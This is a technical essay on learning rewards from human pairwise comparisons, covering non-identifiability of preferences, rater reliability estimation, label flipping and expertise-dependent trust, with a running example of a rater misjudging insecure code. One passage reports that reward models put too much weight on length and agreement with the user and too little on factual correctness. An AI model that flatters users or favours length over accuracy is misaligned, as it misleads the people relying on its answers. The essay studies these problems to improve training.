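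### Why a model that predicts choices well may still be wrong

Finding the model that best predicts a rater's choices may not settle whether she lacks competence or has inconsistent preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe that comparison data encode only the probability, for each pair of outputs, of preferring one to the other. When no set of rewards reproduces these probabilities, fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the closest probabilities it can express, giving more weight to pairs that appear often.

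The rewards that best fit a rater's choices can be badly misleading. Suppose Ines picks friendly answers over terse ones, terse over formal, and formal over friendly, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so the fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, as though she had no preferences.

A wrong model of the rater can also predict her choices better than a roughly correct one. Suppose that over 100 days Ines picks finished code without explanations on the 95 days when she has a deadline, and picks explanations on the five quiet days. A model in which she doesn't care about explanations will always predict finished code, and will be right 95% of the time. A second model correctly represents her as wanting to learn but giving in to deadlines. If it is wrong about whether she has a deadline on 10% of the days, it will predict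 only 90% of her choices correctly. A developer who keeps the model with the better predictions will conclude that she doesn't want to learn, and that model will go on predicting finished code after the deadlines have stopped and she has started picking explanations.

Her choice of tidy code is a harder case, because two models predict it perfectly. She may value tidiness for its own sake, or she may value safety and believe that tidy code is safe. The models' predictions differ only if something changes that belief.

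### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general theorem about this difficulty. They split an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and other errors. An explanation fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed behaviour. To rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the difficulty, they assume we know what the person would do in every situation.

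Any set of observed choices is compatible with every possible reward. This theorem has a one-line proof, which is that for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Ines's choice of tidy code, for example, is consistent with her wanting her shop to fail or wanting nothing at all. Since the choices rule out no reward, for any course of action a system might take, there is some possible reward under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

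This problem is more serious than the confusion between β and the size of the rewards, which leaves the ranking of outputs intact. Watching a person in more tasks doesn't solve it either, although with a perfectly rational person, enough different tasks would reveal any wants that a single task missed.

An absurd planner is easy to dismiss, and the natural way to do so is to prefer simpler explanations. Most of the paper argues that this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Here are five explanations of Ines's habit of picking tidy code, adapted from their constructions:

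| What Ines wants | How she chooses | What a system would give her if it accepted this |
|---|---|---|
| Safe code | Picks what she believes serves her aim best, and believes that tidy code is safe | The safe code |
| Unsafe code | Picks what she believes serves her aim worst, and believes that tidy code is safe | The flawed code |
| To pick whatever she in fact picks | Picks what she wants most | The tidy code |
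| To avoid whatever she in fact picks | Picks what she wants least | The clumsy code |
| Nothing | Picks tidy code whatever she wants | Anything |

The last three are the degenerate explanations, which only restate the behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The degenerate ones need only that description and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest explanations that fit.

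A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation of the buyers' choices would have to include the strength of the effect for each. This part of their argument is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

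The reversed explanation is the most troubling. If a reward and planner fit the choices, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because the two reversals cancel out and leave the behaviour identical. Under this explanation in the table, Ines wants unsafe code but always works against her own aim. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original, so favouring simpler explanations hardly helps to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

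The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry. If we change the sign of β and of every reward, their product stays the same. Developers rule this out by requiring β to be zero or more, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they value. The choices provide no evidence for that requirement.

Some technical fixes exist, but they help little. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions. They argue that the problem remains even if the measure of complexity includes running time. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others would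 take their place.

They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. They don't think the problem is hopeless. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, because it ignores systematic errors, and assuming only that the explanation is simple is too weak, but there are many options in between.

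### How far shared assumptions and knowledge of the task go

People often agree about what someone wants and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to people too. A system could use these assumptions, and they would probably be enough for Ines's code. Almost anyone would assume that a shop owner doesn't want strangers reading her customers' data, and would conclude that she had missed the flaw.

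People agree less when the normative question is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Ines picks finished code under a deadline after saying that she wants to learn, some observers will see weakness of will and others a sensible change of priorities. Asking her wouldn't fully resolve this, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

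Knowledge of the task can also help. If the rater's job is to mark which of two sums is correct, the task determines what she should aim for. A developer who assumes she is trying to do this can count her wrong answers as failures of competence. When raters are asked for their preferences, the facts alone are not enough to identify a mistake. A security test can prove that the tidy code is flawed, but we need a further assumption to conclude that Ines minds the flaw.

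Interpreting a choice also requires knowing what the person believed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Alice is rational in both cases, but her rewards are exact opposites.

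If we watched Alice play when she could see Bob's cards, we could learn from her choice which she wanted, assuming she acts on what she wants. Showing Ines the flaw would work the same way. We could also look inside Alice's decision process to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a computer program, we would have to read the code and be confident that the variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a human brain.

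### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that under certain conditions, a person's uncertainty makes her preferences easier to infer.

The main example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She could mistakenly treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one. If she minimises expected harm, she treats whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad she considers each mistake. If her threshold is 20%, she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4.

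If every case were clear, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and we would learn nothing about how they weigh treating a healthy person against sending a sick one home. We need borderline cases to find a doctor's threshold, the probability of illness above which the doctor treats. If patients' probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 74 observed decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are half as common, it takes twice as many decisions.

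The method also works for some doctors who don't make the best decisions. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If we know this, we can calculate the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone, and find the threshold as before. If we don't know which measurements she uses, we need a further technical condition and more decisions, and the guarantee requires four times as many decisions to halve the margin of error, instead of twice as many. Laidlaw and Russell also show that if we know only that a doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, and not what form her errors take, we can't identify the threshold even from unlimited data.

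This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann by showing that a limited set of assumptions can be enough to recover a preference from imperfect decisions. It doesn't refute them, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is better than an incorrect one. That assumption rules out the reversed doctor, who wants patients to die and is bad at getting what she wants. It is a reasonable normative assumption, but it doesn't come from the doctor's decisions.

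The result also depends on knowing how likely each patient is to be ill, and on the doctor judging those probabilities correctly from the information she uses. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but believes every borderline patient is twice as likely to be ill as they really are. She will start treating at a true probability of 10%. An observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will mistake her false belief for a stronger fear of missing a heart attack, and conclude that she considers it nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

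*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* covers a related case, in which we know neither the person's beliefs nor her values. Once we fix the scale of her values, her choices under uncertainty can reveal how closely she follows expected value, which corresponds to β. But they are only weak evidence of what she believes and values. Much of the advantage that Laidlaw and Russell found therefore disappears when we don't know her beliefs.

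Ines can't judge the code herself, so to apply the method to her, a chatbot could tell her the probability that each piece of tidy code has a flaw and record when she switches to the clumsy version. If she switched at 2%, that would imply she considers using flawed code 49 times as bad as using clumsy code when the tidy version had no flaw. This inference requires her to believe the figure and weigh it as the theory assumes. Many people give small probabilities too much weight, and if Ines treated 2% as though it were 6%, the true ratio would be about 16. The method can't be applied to her choices about tone, because there is no correct answer for her to be uncertain about.

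## Estimating one reliability score for each rater

If raters differ in how well they judge, a developer will want to trust some more than others. Developers could test raters on questions with known answers, but most comparisons of chatbot responses have no answer key. They can instead estimate each rater's reliability, meaning how well the rater's judgements track the reward, from the pattern of agreement among raters. This works only if raters who agree tend to do so because they are right.

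### Scoring raters without an answer key

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B, and we have no prior reason to favour either. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. Each vote for B gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for B, and together they give 2.25 to 1 if the raters err independently. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, so A is the better answer with 80% probability, even though the majority picked B.

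The calculation needs the raters' accuracies, which we could count if we knew the right answers. Expectation-maximisation estimates both by alternating between them:

1. Guess the right answer to each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often they picked the guessed answer.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to raters with higher scores, as in the example above.
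4. Score the raters again with partial credit, so that picking an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 of a point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

Dawid and Skene introduced this use of the algorithm in a 1979 statistics paper on observers' error rates. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes their paper as foundational work on learning from unreliable labels.

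Suppose the same three raters judge many comparisons and err independently. The expert agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Scoring each rater against the majority vote gives the expert 82% and the others 76%. After many more rounds, the scores settle at the correct values, 90% for the expert and 60% for the others.

### When two raters share a misconception

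Now suppose the two weaker raters both believe, as Ines does, that tidy code is safe. In 30% of comparisons, this belief leads both of them to the wrong answer. In the rest, each is right 86% of the time, independently of the other, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. The expert is right 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison.

| | Expert agrees with each of the others | The other two agree with each other | Final score of the expert | Final score of each of the others |
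|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| Shared misconception | 58% | 83% | 60% | 91% |

Scoring against the majority vote now gives the expert 67% and the others 91%. The next round lowers the expert's score to 61%, and the scores settle at 60% and 91%, almost exactly the reverse of the raters' true accuracies. From then on, the procedure follows the two weaker raters whenever they agree. Its final answers are right 67% of the time, while the expert alone would have been right 90% of the time. A developer who used these scores to decide whom to ask would also stop asking the expert.

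More comparisons don't help, and the rounds lead to the wrong scores even if we start from the correct ones of 90% and 60%. If we assume that raters make errors independently, the best explanation for two raters agreeing 83% of the time is that both are usually right. Only information from outside the votes, such as a security test of the code, could show that the expert was right.

### From right answers to rewards

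The basic procedure needs several raters to judge the same pair, which most preference datasets don't provide. Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) removes this requirement by linking comparisons through the outputs' rewards. If an output has won most of its other comparisons, a vote against it is some evidence that the rater is unreliable.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula. Let P be the chance that the simplest Bradley-Terry model gives to picking A over B. A rater then picks A with probability

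qP + (1 − q)(1 − P)

Here q is the rater's reliability. A rater with q = 1 follows the model, one with q = 0.5 guesses, and one with q = 0 reverses every answer. According to Shejole and colleagues, the original method needs some comparisons with known answers to set the first values of q, and there is no proof that its estimates converge.

This differs from giving each rater a separate β. Suppose two raters both pick the better output 68% of the time when the reward gap is 1, one because q is 0.9 and the other because β is 0.78. When the gap is 5, the first picks the better output 89% of the time and the second 98%. The first resembles someone who sometimes hits the wrong button, however easy the comparison is, while the second resembles someone who has trouble only with close calls. With enough close and easy comparisons, we could tell which description fits a rater better, though neither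 describes a misconception.

### Why one average β is not enough

Fitting one average β to the whole group would be simpler, but a mixed group doesn't choose like a single rater of middling reliability. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. The raters in the paper differ in their rewards, which includes differences in β as a special case because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling the rewards.

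An example with three outputs shows this for β. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that half the raters guess (β = 0) while the other half have a β of 2. In the pooled choices, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, which is 0.80 in log-odds for each pair. Reward gaps add up in a single Bradley-Terry model, so the log-odds of A over C would have to be 1.60, meaning A beats C 83% of the time. In the mixed group, A beats C only 74% of the time, and no choice of rewards or β can remove the mismatch. Using the true rewards with the average β of 1 gives 88% for A over C. The group's figure stays below 75% however large the reward gap becomes, because half the raters are guessing.

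The mismatch can also change which output ranks first. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the other lengths, so standard training ranks them first. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous choices. A partial correction is possible if the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

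### Learning rewards and β together

Shejole and colleagues estimate the rewards and each rater's β at the same time. They let β run from −1 to 1, where a negative value means the rater tends to pick the worse output. To fix the scale, they give the rewards an average of zero and a standard spread.

The unknown that their version of expectation-maximisation fills in is an extra variable for each comparison, instead of the right answer. It replaces the S-shaped choice curve with a quadratic one, whose best values have an exact formula. Each round works as follows:

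1. Give each comparison a weight, w. It is 1/4 when the current estimates predict an even split, and smaller when they make a confident prediction.
2. Keep the rewards fixed and update each rater's β. If d is the reward of the output they picked minus the reward of the one they rejected, the new β is the sum of d over their comparisons, divided by twice the sum of w × d².
3. Keep every β fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times before returning to step 1.

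For example, suppose a rater has judged many pairs with a reward gap of 1 and picked the better output two-thirds of the time. With the rewards held fixed and β starting at the default of 0.8, the formula gives 0.70 and then 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of the rater's 2-to-1 odds of picking the better output.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round comes close to the best values available in that round, and that the fit to the data never gets worse. This doesn't imply that the final values are the true ones, and the proof holds only under narrow conditions. Every reward must lie within 0.1 of zero, so even a rater with a β of 1 would pick the better output at most 55% of the time. No rater's comparisons may form a loop, so someone who has compared A with B and B with C cannot also compare A with C, which excludes the data in which a cyclic ranking would appear. The number of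 comparisons must also grow with the number of raters multiplied by the number of items. That product is about 37 million in the larger of their two real datasets, which has 250,249 comparisons.

In the larger dataset, FaceAge, 4,091 crowdworkers judged which of two faces was older, with true ages as the answer key. In the smaller one, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows the share of pairs that each method put in the right order.

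| | Simple Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Shejole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Reading passages | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The gains are small, perhaps partly because FaceAge already excludes workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference. The new method's clearest advantage over Crowd-BT is speed. It took about 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

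Reliability scores mattered more when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad workers, who made up as much as 44% of the pool. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately reversed their answers. Simple Bradley-Terry then performed much worse, while the methods that estimate reliability still performed well. In simulations with few comparisons and no one reversing their answers, the simple model did better because it had fewer numbers to estimate. None of the artificial workers shared a false belief about what they were judging, so these tests don't cover the case in which the expert loses.

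### How likely each label is to be correct

Cao and colleagues apply the same idea to training language models. They mainly build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their method, RE-PO, the model in training supplies the guess about the right answer. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's pick being truly better, and η the rater's reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

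c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If η is 0.9, a label has a 69% probability of being correct when the model gives it a 20% chance, and a 32% probability when the model gives it a 5% chance. The rater's new reliability is the average of c over their labels, and training updates it gradually.

Ordinary DPO pulls the model towards each label with a force proportional to 1 − p, which RE-PO replaces with c − p. The force falls from 0.95 to 0.27 for the label at 5%, and from 0.99 to 0.07 for one at 1%. For a rater with η above one half, c is always larger than p, so the pull weakens but never reverses, although Cao and colleagues describe training as reversing direction on labels that are probably wrong.

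RE-PO can catch obvious labeling errors. One prompt required a single number and nothing else. The answer labeled as better gave the right number but then added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

In theory, RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the model learns those probabilities partly from the same raters. If it has learned to score tidy code higher, a security engineer who keeps rejecting tidy code will look unreliable, just as the expert did in the three-rater example. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method treat wrong labels as reliable.

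They tested RE-PO with four training methods on two small, now dated models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, adjusting for length. RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight cases, by between 1.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%. That gain depended heavily on starting η at 0.9, since starting it at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave only about 31%. Label smoothing, which makes every label a little less certain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

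The data in these tests didn't identify the raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person. The gains must have come from treating some labels as less reliable than others. Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, where RE-PO raised the win rate of DPO from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. They didn't compare RE-PO with a version that gives all 227 annotators the same reliability, so we can't tell how much scoring each annotator separately contributed.

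### Raters with few judgements

A score based on only a few judgements is unreliable. Shejole and colleagues pull β towards zero for raters with so few, which treats a new rater as if they were guessing at random. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) instead pulls their scores towards the average rater's.

PEBS works with scores from 0 to 100, which people use differently. Some are generous, and some keep to a narrow range. For each rater, it fits a straight line that converts the reward model's output into that person's score. The line has a slope, which is how much the person's score rises for each unit of reward, and an offset, which sets how generous they are overall. PEBS then blends the rater's own slope with the average slope, and does the same for the offset. The rater's own value gets a weight of

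τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. V falls as ratings accumulate. Suppose the average slope is 1, a rater's own slope is 2, and V equals τ² after ten ratings. The blended slope is 1.5 after ten ratings and 1.8 after 40.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. For 1,394 raters with between 6 and 144 ratings each, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points with one shared line, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with blending. Blending did worse than the shared line with about three ratings per rater but better once a rater had given five, while separate lines needed 20 ratings to beat the shared line. Blending helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. It pulls raters with the fewest ratings hardest towards the average, which could erase real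 differences if those raters come mostly from under-represented groups.

Most of the improvement came from the offset, which doesn't measure competence, since a generous rater and a strict one can rank every answer identically. PEBS left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. The slope looks more like a measure of reliability, because a guesser's scores would hardly rise with the reward. But Raj found that differences in slope on PRISM came mainly from differences in what raters value, and much less from noise in their ratings. A rater with a shallow slope may care about something the reward model doesn't measure.

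### Flipping a rater's labels

A rater who always picks the worse output is as informative as one who always picks the better one, if we know to reverse their choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces β with a trust value between −1 and 1 for each rater. Raters with values near zero have little influence, and a negative value reverses a rater's choices. Crowd-BT and the method of Shejole and colleagues can also represent raters who always pick the worse output, but they rank a fixed set of items. Hosseini and colleagues train a reward model that can score new behaviour, and use it to train simulated robots.

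Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value changes no prediction, so the choices alone aren't enough to tell which group of raters is reliable. The method follows the majority. Training starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the first step favors the larger group. In simulations with ten raters, this found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones. With one reliable rater and three opposed ones, it failed in all 200 runs, trusting the three opposed raters and reversing the reliable rater's choices.

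In the robot tests, one of four scripted raters always preferred the worse behaviour. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, the method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, the noise-resistant method that filters or reverses individual labels, reached roughly half that rate, and PEBBLE, which has no protection, stayed near zero. RIME doesn't use information about who gave each label, so it can't detect a rater who is always wrong.

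An opponent can be more useful than a guesser. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two guessers and one opponent produced a score of 533. When a third guesser replaced the opponent, the score was 263, though the difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. With more feedback from the first group, signed trust reached about 950, while a version based on Dawid and Skene's approach, which estimates each rater's chance of giving the right label, levelled off at about 850.

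Real raters are unlikely to be wrong about everything. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed their answers only a quarter or half of the time, the trust value was near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored the rater. Ines would probably get a positive value, because her misconception affects only some of her choices.

Flipping a rater's choices is dangerous when the rater simply has different values. Hosseini and colleagues warn that it could override a legitimate minority view. If most raters like friendly answers and one consistently prefers formal ones, a negative trust value counts that person's choices as support for friendliness, which would do more harm than ignoring them.

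### Scoring ordinary users

Ordinary users know what they wanted from their own questions, but nobody checks whether they read both answers. Developers also can't easily ask them to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. They write the chance of picking the stronger model's answer as

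1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user whose η is 0.2 picks it in about 27. The calculation uses only which model won each comparison, so it doesn't require reading the answers.

We can't estimate η from a user's choices unless we know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or clicking mostly at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of comparisons. Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for every user, but this assumption fails if some users ask questions that the weaker model answers just as well.

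They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were made at random. They then estimated each user's attentiveness, dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of users, and trained a language model on the remaining choices. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

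| Source of prompts | Mix of users | All users | Top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly attentive, some casual | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies continuously | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly attentive, some casual | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies continuously | 67% | 68% |

The method needs a real difference between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

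In this simulation, a low score can only mean inattention. A real user like Ines might read both answers carefully and still pick the stronger model's answer only half the time, because she can't judge code. She might even favour the weaker model's answer if its code looks tidier. Since η can't fall below zero, the method would then class her as someone who clicks at random.

### What a single score hides

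Raters can have the same score for very different reasons. Each rater in the table below agrees 70% of the time with the answer that the procedure counts as correct.

| Why the rater disagrees 30% of the time | What happens if we give all her choices less weight |
|---|---|
| She understands 40% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. | We lose some of what she knows about the comparisons she understands. |
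| She hits the wrong button in 30% of comparisons. | Little harm, because her slips are equally likely everywhere. |
| She prefers friendly answers on most days and formal ones on the others. | We treat a change in what she wants as a mistake. |
| She always wants formal answers, and most raters want friendly ones in 30% of the comparisons. | The majority overrules her about her own preferences. |

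The assumption behind the score is that every choice is equally likely to be wrong, which is true only of the second rater. Estimating the 70% more accurately wouldn't help with the other three, because it is already correct for all four.

Ines could also score 70% if 30% of her comparisons depended on a security flaw and she got all of those wrong and the rest right. The score would then give her choices too much weight on security and too little on everything else.

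## Letting reliability depend on the question

Giving each rater a separate reliability for each kind of question would avoid this. Ines can see which of two answers is shorter, but can only guess which way of storing passwords is safer. A developer could give full weight to her choices about length and almost none to her choices about passwords. In the formula, β would then depend on both the rater and the comparison, instead of on the rater alone.

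The standard formula already treats some questions as harder than others, because it predicts more mistakes when the reward gap is small. Small gaps seem to be common. In the experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), pairs of answers drawn at random for the same prompt behaved much like pairs picked for their similarity. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a rater needs to know to see it. Ines can't tell which of her two pieces of code is better, even though they differ greatly in value.

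### Ability and difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built an early model of this kind for labelling images. It estimates the ability of each rater, the difficulty of each image and the correct label, all at the same time. The chance that a rater labels an image correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−a × e))

Here a is the rater's ability and e is how easy the image is. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with ability in place of β and ease in place of the reward gap.

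| | Easy image (e = 1) | Hard image (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Able rater (a = 2) | 88% | 55% |
| Weak rater (a = 0.5) | 62% | 51% |

A mistake on a hard image therefore counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one. Designers of school and aptitude tests had already modelled ability and difficulty together, but their methods assume that the true labels are known, according to UCSD slides on the model. Whitehill and colleagues infer the labels from the votes, and their model beat majority voting on simulated and real data. In the real data, which UCSD published, online workers judged whether photographs showed a Duchenne smile, the kind that involves the muscles around the eyes. Expert coders supplied the reference labels.

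With a single ability score, the better of two raters is better on every image, so the model can't represent a chemist and a lawyer who each outperform the other in their own field. Later models of image labelling allow for this by giving each rater several abilities and each item several kinds of difficulty. If Ines has an ability of 2 on style and 0 on security, she will judge correctly 88% of the time when a comparison depends only on style, 50% when it depends only on security, and 73% when it depends equally on both.

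### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought this idea to learning from comparisons. They define expertise as the ability to assess behaviour reliably according to one's own preferences, which is close to what competence means here. Each rater has a function, β(A, B), that depends on the two outputs:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B))))

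The expertise problem is to choose which rater to ask, and about which outputs, when the system doesn't know how each rater's reliability depends on the question. The researchers who posed it knew of no earlier work on choosing raters in RLHF.

They simulated four teachers for two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. Each teacher was most reliable in one region of possible behaviour, where β reached 1, and less reliable further from it. The program learned with PEBBLE, which has no protection against noise and which Li and colleagues also tested. The table gives the average final score over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

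| Teacher | Clips to compare | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those on which several reward models disagree | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Most expert | Those on which several reward models disagree | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
| Most expert | Similar to each other | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Most expert | A combination of the two | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Asking the most expert teacher clearly helped on the walking task. On pole balancing, the gain of 360 points is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so five runs aren't enough to rule out chance. Daniels-Koch and Freedman nevertheless call both gains significant. The differences between ways of choosing clips are even smaller.

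They tried comparing similar clips because some comparisons fall outside every teacher's expertise. If the two clips lie in different teachers' regions, no teacher may be able to judge the pair well. The same could happen if a chatbot's two answers took very different approaches, such as writing a piece of code and recommending a commercial product. But similar clips can be uninformative, which may explain the lower score on pole balancing.

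In the experiment, the program could look up each teacher's β, so the results show the benefit of already knowing who is expert. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't possible with people. They suggest training a model of expertise alongside the reward model, or inferring expertise from how much a teacher's responses vary across similar comparisons. Measuring variation would show that Ines is guessing about passwords, but it would also make her look like an expert on tidy code, because her responses there never vary.

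Comparing raters on the same questions gives better evidence if they want the same things. Suppose Ines and a security engineer each pick the better tone 73% of the time, but Ines picks the better password storage method 55% of the time and the engineer picks it 95% of the time. The log-odds of picking the better method are 0.20 for Ines and 2.94 for the engineer. If they share rewards, the engineer's β is about 15 times Ines's on password storage and equal to hers on tone. But we would see the same choices if their β were equal on both and the engineer cared roughly 15 times as much about password security.

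A single rater's choices aren't enough to distinguish changes in β from changes in the reward gap from one question to the next, so a useful model has to restrict how β varies or get its values from another source.

### Setting trust by what raters probably know

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, propose getting those values from a model of the raters' knowledge and judgement. They argue that knowledge gaps, limited resources or cognitive biases may keep raters from judging outputs accurately. In their view, reward models therefore put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. They propose adjusting the Bradley-Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match the rater's true preferences.

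An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), supports the concern about facts. It compared annotators' overall scores for outputs with their ratings of ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The annotators also had trouble judging errors separately from general quality. When an output had been written for a different prompt, they marked it down for factual errors, although whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the prompt.

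The adjustment is easiest to follow if we express the expected match as a value of β for each comparison:

1. Estimate how often raters can recognise the better answer in each kind of comparison. For example, a small test with known answers might show that they spot a factual error 90% of the time in short answers and 55% of the time in long technical ones.
2. Convert these rates into relative values of β. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.20, so if β is 1 for the short answers and errors matter equally in both, it is about 0.09 for the long ones.
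3. Train the reward model on all the comparisons, using the β for each. The pull of each label is β times the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so a label with a β of 0.09 has less than a tenth of the usual maximum pull.

This can change how much reward a model assigns to accuracy. Suppose half the comparisons involve short answers, and raters pick the accurate one 90% of the time. The other half involve long technical answers, and raters pick the accurate one only 30% of the time because the inaccurate one sounds more confident. If accuracy is worth the same in both halves, the short answers alone imply a reward gap of 2.20 between accurate and inaccurate answers. The table shows the gap a developer would estimate from all the data, with β set to 1 for the short answers.

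| β for the long technical answers | Estimated reward gap in favour of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (the standard method) | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 2.20 |

Lowering β removes most of the damage here, even though the raters' errors are systematic. This works because the developer knows where the errors are and has other comparisons that show what the raters want. If raters had misjudged the short answers too, reducing the weight of the long ones wouldn't have helped.

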